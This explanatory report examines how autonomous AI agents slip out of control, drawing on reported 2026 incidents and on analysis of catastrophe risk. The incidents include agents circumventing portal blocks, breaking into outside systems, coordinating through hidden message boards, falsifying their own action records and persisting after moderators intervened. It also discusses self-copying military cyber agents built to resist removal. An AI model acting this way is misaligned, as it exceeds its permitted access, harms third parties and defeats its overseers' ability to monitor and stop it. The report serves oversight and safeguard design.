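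Agents can now complete much longer tasks than they could a few years ago. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, compared with about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023. In May 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

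METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a correction in March cut its figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. A time horizon doesn't measure how long an agent runs, since a model may be much faster at a task that takes a person five hours, or how long people leave agents alone. But people have more reason to leave an agent alone when it can finish the job, and developers are building agents for this kind of use. In a report on AI safety research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) found that releases of agents accelerated sharply in 2025 and that the agents' autonomy rose in parallel.

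### Wider permissions

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database although its user had told it to change nothing. Stix and colleagues distinguish an AI system's permissions from its affordances, meaning what its surroundings make possible, which helps explain the deletion. The user's instruction took away the agent's permission to change the database but left it with a working connection that let it do so.

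The cap mattered far more than correction time here, because the same mistake would have deleted nothing if the agent had only been able to read the database.

Nobody can list in advance everything an agent with internet access can do. A badly protected website or a publicly exposed password can extend its reach, so it may be able to do much more than its operator expects.

### Fewer approval points

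An approval point limits the damage to roughly one action at a time, as with Scharre's drone that waits for a controller's approval before each attack. An odd request may also be the supervisor's first sign of trouble. Both benefits depend on someone reading the requests, and many users of coding agents don't read them.

No approval point was in place to stop an OpenAI agent from breaking into part of an Australian government website on 18 June 2026 US time (19 June in Australia). OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from a health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

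In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says the portal blocked the agent, which then found a way around the blocks. A person approving the agent's steps would have had to decide whether to accept the refusal. They might have approved the next step anyway, but a request to get around a block is easier to question than another routine search.

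The harm was small. OpenAI found that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but found no evidence that it had accessed patient records or kept a way to get back in. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

The correction time was much longer. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of old test and training runs, but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. It emailed a public address for reporting security flaws, and staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first looked at the email almost 36 hours later. Neither organisation knew about the access while it was happening, so neither could have stopped it. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that without the email the breach "might not have been discovered" (Information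 Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

### Less predictable behaviour

Unlike a worm, which does only what its code specifies, an agent bases its next step on what it has just read. Two models can also respond differently to similar evidence. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three models that attacked real organisations during tests meant to involve only fictional ones.

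The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But the test computers were connected to the internet, because Anthropic and the outside firm running the tests had misunderstood each other. When the models could not find or reach the intended targets, some searched elsewhere.

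Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional one. In four runs it broke in and took login details, and it reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Its written reasoning, the text a model generates while working through a task, shows that it recognised the company as real in all four runs. It carried on anyway, reasoning in two of them that the real company must be part of the exercise.

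Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of code. Early in the run, it correctly concluded that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. But it then decided that the internet it was using was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. The package ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, and the model used login details from that company to get further into its systems.

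The third, an unnamed research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the target was real and stopped by itself.

These incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. A failure this rare would be hard to find by testing an agent a few hundred times, but Anthropic ran enough tests for it to happen repeatedly. The rate applies only to these exercises, which instructed the models to attack something.

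Nobody at Anthropic stopped any of the attacks while they were happening. PyPI's security system removed the package after about an hour. The earliest incident dated from April, but Anthropic did not begin the review that uncovered it until 23 July. It halted all its cybersecurity tests that day and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The two affected organisations it was able to contact had not noticed anything.

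Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' aims. That fairly describes the mistake about internet access, which resembles the F-22 failure at the date line because in both cases the operators misjudged where their system would run. The description is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after the mistake had become apparent. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever it had concluded about its surroundings.

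### More copies at once

Anthropic began its review because of a much larger incident at OpenAI. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had broken in during a test called ExploitGym.

The test measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had left off some of the safeguards it uses with the public to measure the models' full ability. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

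OpenAI's technical report says the trouble began in May. On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note asking for the file in an internal software store that other agents also used. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and they came to use the store as a message board. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet. An internal team saw signs of the message board and the internet access at about that time, but the people who handled security incidents did not learn how significant the message board was.

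On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents had generated so much traffic that the software store crashed. OpenAI took the store offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July.

By the next day the agents had a new message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

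Many of these agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the attack. The agents had soon worked out the answers by a shortcut, but they assumed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the scorer. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the attack could not have improved their scores, and the agents, like Wiener's bottle factory, kept working towards a target after the work had stopped being useful.

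If copies act separately, 700 agents can do up to 700 times the damage of one. Copies that communicate can do more, because each can use what the others discover. On 10 July one agent found working login details for Hugging Face that someone had left exposed on the internet, and posted them on the board. The next day the same agent found a way to obtain data from Hugging Face's servers. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it on the board, and hundreds stopped other work to join in. METR thinks that a single agent of similar ability, even a long-running one, would probably not have achieved some of the group's results.

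The agents also influenced one another's decisions. One paused because it had concluded that the attack was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first continued as though someone with authority had approved it. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But of 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined it.

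The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. The attack slowed early on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended at the same moment for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July.

OpenAI still did not know that its agents were responsible. Some of the agents went on to attack OpenAI's own research systems, and an alert about this on 19 July led staff to stop the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July, staff connected the activity to Hugging Face, and by 25 July they had shut down the research model behind most of it.

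METR's account is the most independent one available, but it has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, looked almost entirely at the week of the attack and did not check OpenAI's own report. OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It also acknowledged that wanting companies to stay willing to invite investigators had affected some of its drafting decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

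### How long did it take to notice?

The three disclosures give rough dates for when each developer discovered what its agents had done to outside organisations:

| Incident | Began | Developer found out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest of Anthropic's three | April | 23–24 July | About three months |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | Up to 55 days |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | Nine days |

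In Anthropic's case, noticing the problem took almost all of the correction time. In the Medicare case, noticing took up to two-thirds of it, and OpenAI then waited at least 29 days before telling the Australian government. Before the attack on Hugging Face, deciding what to do was also a problem. The alert of 27 June came only a day after agents had taken administrator-level control of the software store, and two weeks before the attack. Staff traced the alert to the right test but judged it harmless enough to let the run continue. Stopping that run might not have prevented the attack, which came from new runs after the store had been rebuilt, but it could have given OpenAI time to investigate the message board.

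More cases have since come to light, including one that independent researchers uncovered. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI agents had used a little-visited German programming wiki as a message board for about two months, making more than 15,000 edits. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, an agent posted a workaround for the others on a backup page.

By October 2026 OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving its agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company was searching its records back to November 2025, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. The number of known incidents partly depends on how hard companies have looked, so we can't tell from it how quickly incidents are increasing or which company has the most.

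### Are these still simple systems?

By most standards, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not simple. They found previously unknown security flaws, divided up work and argued over tactics. They also fit well with Thapa and colleagues' description of "frontier AI", which differs from narrow AI in its ability to adapt to its circumstances, combine different kinds of information and use outside tools.

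METR found that at least 20 per cent of the agents it studied showed a clear interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, something a thermostat or an ordinary software fault does not do. In the cases it examined, the agents reasoned about fooling the automatic scorer, not people, but a person reading the records could still be misled. The agents on the German wiki also tried to keep going after people intervened, and both behaviours suggest some tendency to resist control.

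The simpler description fits the other incidents better. Kwon called the Medicare breach "not super-sophisticated", and Anthropic's models gained access with basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords. Replit's agent did its damage with one badly chosen action. None of these incidents required an AI with lasting aims of its own, and even the Hugging Face agents were pursuing a test score.

Many of the human mistakes were also familiar from older systems. OpenAI's staff received a warning and let the system run, somewhat like Knight Capital, which kept trading while its technicians looked for the fault. Anthropic had not checked that its test computers were sealed off. Greater intelligence made the Hugging Face attack possible, but it does not explain why OpenAI took so long to stop its agents.

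### The case that autonomy can become safer

Better judgement could lower the risk by reducing the number of errors, even if agents worked for longer. Anthropic points out that the newest of its three models was the only one to stop once it recognised a real target. The company cautions that this was not a controlled comparison and that even this model went further than it should have. The result is encouraging, but one model stopping in one run is weak evidence of a trend.

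OpenAI reported a larger effect. After the attack, it measured how readily a model would compromise its surroundings during ExploitGym. Giving the model the instructions and supporting software used in ChatGPT could cut this tendency by a factor of more than 100. If the error rate in the earlier example fell by a factor of 100, the chance of a serious error between half-hourly reviews would drop from 45 per cent to 0.6 per cent, and the chance over an eight-hour run would be about 9 per cent. But OpenAI measured only one kind of misbehaviour in one test, so the improvement may be much smaller elsewhere.

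Automated monitoring could help developers notice problems sooner. OpenAI already used AI to check the written reasoning of many of its agents, but not in the tests that led to the attack. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but this is the company's own judgement, made with hindsight. There is also some evidence from practice. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that real-time monitoring allowed OpenAI to tell the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, compared with 12 weeks for Medicare.

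OpenAI staff are now also supposed to pause the activity after the most serious alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the alert on 27 June had counted as serious enough, the staff on call would have needed a reason to let the test continue under such a rule.

Records of the attack on Hugging Face suggest how much an agent might do in half an hour. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. That is an average of one every 22 seconds, or about 80 in 30 minutes, less than half a per cent of the total. The agent acted faster than this at times, and the count leaves out any actions that Hugging Face could not recover.

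Hugging Face also used AI to defend itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI-assisted monitoring first flagged the intrusion, and AI agents analysed the attack in hours instead of the usual days. The company first tried commercial models for the analysis, but their safety filters rejected the attack commands it needed to examine, so it had to switch to a model it could run on its own computers.

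False alarms limit how much monitoring can achieve. Suppose a monitor had caught all six harmful runs in Anthropic's review but had also flagged 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It would have raised about 1,410 false alarms, or 235 for every real one. Staff facing that many would be under pressure to dismiss them quickly, and pausing work for each would cause frequent delays.

Monitoring also depends on a trustworthy record of what an agent has done. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR examined, agents had falsified part of that record. All the examples METR found were small trials, but it could not rule out having missed better-hidden ones.

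People may also find it hard to check the monitors. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues warn that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, which could leave human operators unable to verify whether the oversight works. METR's investigators had a similar problem. They had six days to analyze more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they gave much of the work to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

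## Could this lead to a catastrophe without superintelligence?

People eventually contained the worms, outages and AI agents that got out of control over the past four decades, and most victims recovered. A catastrophe would be far worse. Dubber and Lazar use the legal scholar Richard Posner's definition: an event of low or unknown probability that would cause enormous losses, often including harm that can't be measured in money. Posner ranked the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 200,000 people, at the lower end of catastrophes, below pandemics and large asteroid strikes.

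Dubber and Lazar think a military AI cyber agent could cause a catastrophe, even though it would be much less capable than the superintelligence that many accounts of AI catastrophe begin with. Such an agent is a fully autonomous program that plans and carries out cyberattacks for a state. They think AI safety researchers have overlooked this danger by concentrating on superintelligent machines with the wrong goals, and military ethicists by concentrating on killer robots.

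### The argument

Their case rests on four premises:

1. AI tools can already carry out most stages of a cyberattack.
2. States have reasons to build such agents, aim them at essential services and put them into use before testing them fully.
3. Software needs no fuel or ammunition, so a runaway agent wouldn't soon stop by itself.
4. An agent that had spread copies of itself around the world might survive attempts to remove it.

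If all four are true, a state could lose control of a weapon designed to attack power, water and fuel supplies, and people might be unable to get rid of it. This could happen after the state releases the agent, or the agent might escape during development.

Dubber and Lazar illustrate the idea with an agent that a state has told to disrupt another country's election. A planning program directs other programs that search the web, probe networks, find security flaws and write malicious code. From stolen documents, the agent learns that the electoral commission prints its voter rolls a week before polling day, so it wipes the servers and backups the day before printing. The example is hypothetical, and when they wrote in 2025 there was no public evidence that any state had used a fully autonomous agent of this kind.

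*How Simple Automated Systems Get Out of Control* criticises accounts of superintelligence for relying on a chain of uncertain steps, but its own argument also needs four premises to be true. If the premises were independent, someone who was 80 per cent sure of each should be only 41 per cent sure of all four. At 50 per cent each, the figure would be 6 per cent.

### Can AI carry out a whole attack?

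Dubber and Lazar use a standard model that divides a cyberattack into seven stages, from researching the target to stealing or destroying something. They found AI tools that could complete each of the first six with little or no help. But some of their evidence is weaker than this suggests. For example, Chinese and Iranian hackers asked Google's Gemini for instructions and then carried them out themselves.

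The weakest stage was the last one, in which the agent has to decide for itself what to do inside the target's network. They conceded that nobody had yet shown a planning program could do this reliably, and that combining the separate tools into one system was still difficult.

Test results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, considerably strengthened the premise in 2026. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, this Anthropic model was the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in April.

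AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported in May that a newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. This result is especially relevant because Dubber and Lazar expect military agents to target the services that depend on such systems. They also expected designers to combine several specialised models, but a single general-purpose model achieved these results, so integration may be easier than they thought.

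The simulated networks were much easier targets than many real ones. They had no defenders or defensive software, the model didn't have to break in from outside, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore can't say whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

Slightly better defences could make a long attack much harder. If all 32 steps were equally difficult, a model that completed the whole attack 60 per cent of the time would succeed at each step about 98.4 per cent of the time. Defences that reduced this to 95 per cent would cut its chance of finishing to 19 per cent, and reducing it to 90 per cent would cut that chance to 3 per cent. An attacker could try repeatedly, and ten attempts at 19 per cent each would give an 88 per cent chance of at least one success. But on a real network, the first failure might alert the defenders.

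The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence that the simulations do not, because agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organisations from outside, but none of those organisations ran a power grid or a water supply. AI can now carry out a whole attack on a weakly defended network, but there is no public evidence that it can do the same to well-defended essential services.

### Would a state build one?

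Dubber and Lazar give two reasons why a state might build an autonomous cyberweapon. Threatening another country's electricity or water is a relatively cheap form of coercion, and states already use cyberattacks for it. A state could also build a "cyber dead hand", a system that would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed the government or cut it off from its networks. They think this would appeal most to small countries that can't afford nuclear weapons. Each state would also have a reason to hurry if it thought its rivals were building one.

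States plainly want cyberweapons, but not necessarily ones they can't call back. A government that attacks a power grid to force a concession has to be able to stop the attack, because otherwise the other side gains nothing by giving in.

A dead hand deters an enemy only if the enemy believes it exists and would work, but revealing the security flaws it relies on would let the enemy repair them. Dubber and Lazar make the same point about disclosure when they explain why cyber treaties are hard to verify. But software companies keep repairing flaws anyway, so a dead hand would have to keep finding new ones, which gives its makers a reason to make it more autonomous.

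Nuclear-armed states have indicated that they want to keep AI out of launch decisions, which suggests that governments can refuse automation when the danger is obvious. They may be less careful with a cyberweapon, and one careless state would be enough for the premise to hold. Such carelessness is plausible, since NotPetya's makers released a destructive worm with no publicly known way to recall it.

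### Does software run out of ammunition?

A robot weapon that escapes control will eventually run out of fuel or ammunition, or break down, so Dubber and Lazar compare such an escape to an industrial accident. These limits set the cap in the damage formula. An ordinary worm has almost no such cap, because it can keep running as long as the infected computer does.

An AI agent needs much more computing power than worms like WannaCry and NotPetya, which were only a few hundred kilobytes each, small enough to run on ordinary office computers. If an agent used a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and each took up one byte, the model would fill a terabyte. Running it would take at least 13 specialised chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and copying it over a connection of 100 megabits a second would take about 22 hours.

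Such an agent couldn't double every few seconds as Slammer did. If it doubled daily, it could still grow from one copy to about 1,000 in ten days, but those copies would need about 13,000 suitable chips. A smaller model would spread more easily but would probably be less capable.

The agent would also perform worse with less computing power. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the AISI paper on the simulated attacks, found that models did better the more computing power they used, with no sign that the gains were levelling off. An agent running on stolen computers would probably have less computing power than the same model in its developer's data centre. It would also depend on the electricity and networks it was attacking, so a successful attack on a power grid might switch off some of its copies.

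The premise therefore applies fully to ordinary worms but only partly to advanced AI agents. These agents don't need ammunition, but they do need expensive hardware whose owner can switch it off.

### Could copies survive removal?

A single copy in one data centre would be as vulnerable as a single robot. Dubber and Lazar worry most about an agent that has copied itself across many networks, so that no single disconnection can stop it. Its makers could also split the model into pieces called shards and run each on a different computer. If they kept spare copies of each shard, the agent could replace any it lost, much as the Xerox worm replaced missing segments.

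Spare copies would keep a model available much more of the time. If a model needs 100 computers, and each is available 99 per cent of the time and fails independently, all 100 will be available at once only 37 per cent of the time. With two copies of every shard on separate computers, at least one copy of each will be available 99 per cent of the time.

But Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that delays and limited network capacity would make an agent less responsive and easier to notice if its model were split up. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token has to pass through every shard in turn. With 100 shards and a delay of 50 milliseconds between them, a token would take five seconds and a 1,000-token plan would take about 83 minutes. Dubber and Lazar think this is an engineering problem that a well-funded state could solve within a few years. Until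 then, the makers would have to choose between a fast agent that is easier to find and a slow one that is harder to remove. Even a slow agent could be dangerous if it had already planted ordinary malware that it could trigger quickly.

Evidence about whether AI can copy itself is mixed. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes 11 simplified tasks that test the skills a model would need. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, whereas two models exceeded 60 per cent by summer 2025. The models were best at obtaining money and computing power, but they struggled to copy themselves onto new computers and keep their access, the skills this premise depends on most. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions and had no evidence that any model had tried to copy itself without being told to.

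These results predate the models that completed AISI's simulated attacks, so they may understate what models can do now. Bengio and colleagues also found that models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers, but those checks would not stop an agent that broke into computers instead. The makers of a military agent could also design it to copy itself, so it would not need to think of doing so on its own.

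Dubber and Lazar are right that defenders could never be certain they had found every copy of the agent, but a surviving copy isn't necessarily dangerous. Once the owners of a power grid have repaired the flaw the agent used and changed their passwords, it has to find another way in.

### Three objections and their replies

Dubber and Lazar respond to three objections, one of which is that autonomous agents are too fragile to work without constant human help. AI models fail in situations they weren't prepared for, and an enemy would deliberately try to confuse them. Dubber and Lazar reply that a computer network is easier to interpret than a battlefield because its data follows strict rules and carries labels. WannaCry and NotPetya did enormous damage without being able to adapt.

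The two worms show that a program can be destructive without being clever, but not that an AI agent could operate for months against people trying to mislead it. A label on a packet of data gives its destination, but doesn't indicate whether the computer it came from controls a hospital. Dubber and Lazar accept that they can't dismiss the objection entirely. But an agent's fragility may also make it dangerous. Claude Mythos 5, for example, attacked real computers after wrongly concluding that they were part of a simulation.

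The agent's files would be large, but defenders might still not notice them moving between networks. Dubber and Lazar point to several thefts, including one at the telephone company AT&T in 2024, in which hundreds of gigabytes left a network without anyone noticing in time. They add that an agent could put full copies only on powerful computers that nobody was watching, such as neglected cryptocurrency farms, and leave tiny programs elsewhere that could download the rest later.

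This answer works well for copying the model but less well for running it. The tiny programs might hide on any of billions of devices, but they would be of little use if defenders found every full copy of the model. The full copies could run in far fewer places, and the owners of those machines might notice the electricity the copies used or the other work they displaced.

Dubber and Lazar doubt that states could solve the problem by agreeing to ban such agents, as they have agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, because cyberweapons are cheap, easy to deny and hard to inspect. Code also spreads in a way that nuclear material can't, as the Shadow Brokers showed when they published EternalBlue. Dubber and Lazar worry that a ban would make defenders complacent without stopping criminals or the most reckless states.

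The spread of AI models supports them on this point. Once a developer publishes the parameters of a model, known as an open-weight model, anyone can download it and the developer can't recall it. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's finding that these models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months previously. If that gap holds, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview's April results by November 2026. But AISI cautions that its finding doesn't predict whether they will reproduce a jump as large as Mythos Preview's.

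A ban could still reduce the danger without eliminating it, because the states with the most money and skill might comply. Dubber and Lazar think these are the states that could work out how to run a scattered model.

### Reasons to doubt a catastrophe

The simplest reason for doubt is that computer worms have had decades to cause a catastrophe and haven't. Slammer ran out of victims and network capacity, registering a web address stopped most of WannaCry, and companies rebuilt their computers after NotPetya. This is evidence that ordinary recovery works, but most of those worms couldn't change their methods when defenders responded, and the victims could rely on electricity, telephones and outside help while they recovered.

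In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities needed for loss of control, but were not yet capable enough for it to happen. Agents lost track of long tasks and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. A system would also need to combine several abilities over a long period in real conditions, which they considered beyond systems at the time.

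Their assessment came before Mythos Preview's results and the discovery of the attack on Hugging Face. By July, an international group including some of the same experts had become more concerned. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues said that behaviour that undermines human control was a major practical problem for safety testing and an early warning of loss of control, but they didn't say that AI could now escape control permanently.

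The February assessment also applies imperfectly to military agents. It lists three conditions for loss of control: ability, inclination and opportunity. A military agent's makers might supply the inclination and opportunity themselves by designing it to hide, resist removal and enter important networks, which would leave only its ability in doubt.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for calm in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society because organisations are slow to change. They expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes could endanger people. They argue that ordinary safety measures such as monitoring, fail-safes and restricted permissions can keep people in control. They think societies should become more resilient instead of planning around superintelligence.

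Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that electricity companies will soon hand their control rooms to AI, but it offers less protection from an attack, because an attacker can use AI against a company that has never adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue more convincingly that defenders can use AI too. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report that new models have increased the number of security flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. This helps defenders if they repair the flaws before attackers exploit them, but many owners are slow to make repairs, as they were before Slammer.

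### How bad have past cases been?

The scale from Stix and colleagues gives a rough idea of how far past cases were from a catastrophe. They designed it for AI, but their conversion from dollars works for any loss. It runs from 0, for a loss of $1, to 100, for a loss of $550 trillion, their estimate for human extinction:

position = 100 × log(loss in dollars) / log(550 trillion)

Each tenfold increase in the loss adds just under seven points. Their $1.4 billion threshold for loss of control comes out at 62.

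The table also includes a worst-case estimate from 2004. In *A Worst-Case Worm*, the computer scientists Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson estimated that a worm attacking widely used Windows services and carrying a highly destructive program could plausibly cause $50 billion or more in direct damage in the United States.

| Case | Estimated loss | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | $100,000 to $10 million | 34 to 47 |
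| Knight Capital | $460 million | 59 |
| WannaCry | About $4 billion, very uncertain | 65 |
| NotPetya | $4.9 billion to $10 billion | 66 to 68 |
| Weaver and Paxson's worst-case worm | $50 billion | 73 |
| Human extinction | $550 trillion | 100 |

The figures are not adjusted for inflation, but even if prices had doubled, a case would move by only two points. Two other cases almost certainly exceed the threshold. The CrowdStrike outage would exceed it if the losses averaged $165 for each of the 8.5 million affected computers, and the 2003 blackout would if they averaged $28 for each of the 50 million people affected.

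Even the highest common estimate of NotPetya's damage is at most a fifth of the $50 billion in Weaver and Paxson's worst case. Their figure is a rough speculation from more than 20 years ago, when companies depended less on computers but also defended them less well. They thought a worm without any AI could do far more damage than any has done since. But a $50 billion loss would not necessarily be a catastrophe in Posner's sense, because a rich country can absorb it if few people die.

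The scale doesn't mark where a costly accident becomes a catastrophe. In the "bounded" category alone, the largest loss is nearly 400,000 times the smallest. The least expensive scenario for which Stix and colleagues could estimate a cost comes to about $30 billion, three times the highest common estimate for NotPetya. Their measure of persistence covers stopping further harm, but not repairing the damage already done.

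### From a costly accident to a catastrophe

A failure can become a catastrophe when it disrupts many essential services at once and recovery is slow. A company can survive two weeks without email, but a city can't go that long without water. WannaCry showed this on a small scale when it forced English hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. The harm can also grow faster as an outage continues, because hospitals run out of generator fuel and households run out of stored food.

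Simultaneous failures slow recovery because everyone needs the same specialists and spare parts. Suppose an attack disables a number of water plants, and the available crews can repair two plants a day. If N plants fail together, repairs take N/2 days and the average plant waits N/4 days, so the total downtime is:

N × N/4 = N²/4 plant-days

A plant-day is one plant out of service for one day. If each plant also has enough stored water to supply its customers for three days, the results are:

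| Plants that fail together | Days until the last repair | Total downtime in plant-days | Plant-days without any water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 25 | 4 |
| 100 | 50 | 2,500 | About 2,200 |

Ten times as many failures cause 100 times as much downtime and leave customers without water for about 550 times as many plant-days. If crews repaired each of the same 100 plants before the next one failed, each would be back in half a day and nobody would run out of water. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a country that copes well with single failures may still be unprepared for many at once.

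Even if defenders deleted every copy of the agent on the first day of an attack like this, the repairs would still take 50 days. This route to a catastrophe therefore doesn't depend on Dubber and Lazar's most speculative premise, that scattered copies could survive indefinitely.

This scenario depends on disabling many plants at nearly the same time, which is harder because plants use different equipment and software, so an attack that works on one may fail on another. Stuxnet reportedly took five years to prepare for one very specific target. An AI agent that could study hundreds of different plants and adapt its attack to each would remove much of that work. AISI's simulated industrial attack was far more limited, since it involved one undefended system and even the best model failed in 7 of 10 attempts. But a month earlier, AISI had reported that no model could complete it.

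## Which safeguards limit the damage, and how well do they work?

Operators can reduce harm by acting on any part of the damage formula. They can cap what a system may do, run fewer copies until they trust it, or stop it sooner. They can also prepare to manage without it, which matters most when repairs take weeks.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Main cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
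| Hard limit on rate, spending or reach | A system repeats a mistake quickly | Blocks some legitimate work at busy times | Nobody has connected it, or every copy gets its own limit |
| Narrow permissions | One action does all the damage | A less useful system and more work for people | The system finds another way in |
| Staged release | Every copy has the same fault | Good updates arrive later | The fault takes longer to appear than the stages last |
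| Automatic circuit breaker | The failure is too fast for people | Stops healthy systems by mistake | It measures the wrong thing, or cuts off a part that others need |
| Independent kill switch | Nobody foresaw the failure | Equipment and staff that are rarely needed | It depends on the system it is meant to stop |
| Expiry date | Nobody can reach the program | Someone has to renew useful programs | The harm comes before the date |
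| Manual fallback | The system is too important to switch off | Training and spare staff | People have lost the skill |

### Limits set in advance

A hard limit works even if nobody notices the failure, but only if it applies to the right total. Suppose a company lets each copy of an AI agent spend $100 a day. If the company runs 1,000 copies, they can spend $100,000 a day without any of them breaking the rule. The company also needs a limit on their combined spending.

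American brokers have to set such ceilings under the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the SEC adopted in 2010. Their systems must automatically check orders before sending them to an exchange, and reject any that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price, their size, or their duplication of earlier orders.

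The rule had been in force for just over a year when Knight Capital failed. Knight's position limit could not block orders, so the case shows the danger of ignoring the rule but provides little evidence of how well the checks work when brokers comply. NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* lists the new checks among recent improvements to the market, but their successes are hard to count because a blocked order causes no loss to investigate.

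Staged release limits how many copies share a fault. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty update to 1 per cent of the 8.5 million computers that crashed, and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed. The rest would have received the update an hour later, a delay that can matter when an update protects against an attack already under way.

A staged rollout catches a fault only if the fault appears before the rollout finishes. Knight installed its new code over several days without trouble, because nothing activated the fault until the market opened on 1 August. If an update goes to 1 per cent of computers, to 10 per cent an hour later and to the rest an hour after that, a fault that takes three hours to appear will reach every computer before anyone sees it.

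An expiry date is useful for programs that nobody can reach, and operators can make it renewable. Gruetzemacher suggests that autonomous robots should need regular authorisation from equipment under human control, with the check built into their hardware so that software can't override it. If robots needed renewal every day, a runaway one could continue for up to a day. Hourly renewal would reduce that to an hour, but it would also stop any healthy robot that lost its connection for longer than an hour.

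### Stopping a system early

Designers of automatic circuit breakers have to balance missing real failures against stopping healthy systems. A breaker that checks a system once a second and trips wrongly once in a million checks will stop a healthy system about every 12 days. Operators who tire of this may loosen the threshold or disconnect the breaker.

A kill switch can stop failures that nobody thought to measure, but someone has to notice them first. The switch also has to be independent of the system it controls. Two switches that each fail in one incident out of 100 will both fail in only one out of 10,000 if their failures are unrelated. If both also rely on a network that is down in one incident out of 200, they will both fail in about one out of 200. The web address that stopped WannaCry worked partly because it didn't depend on the attackers' computers.

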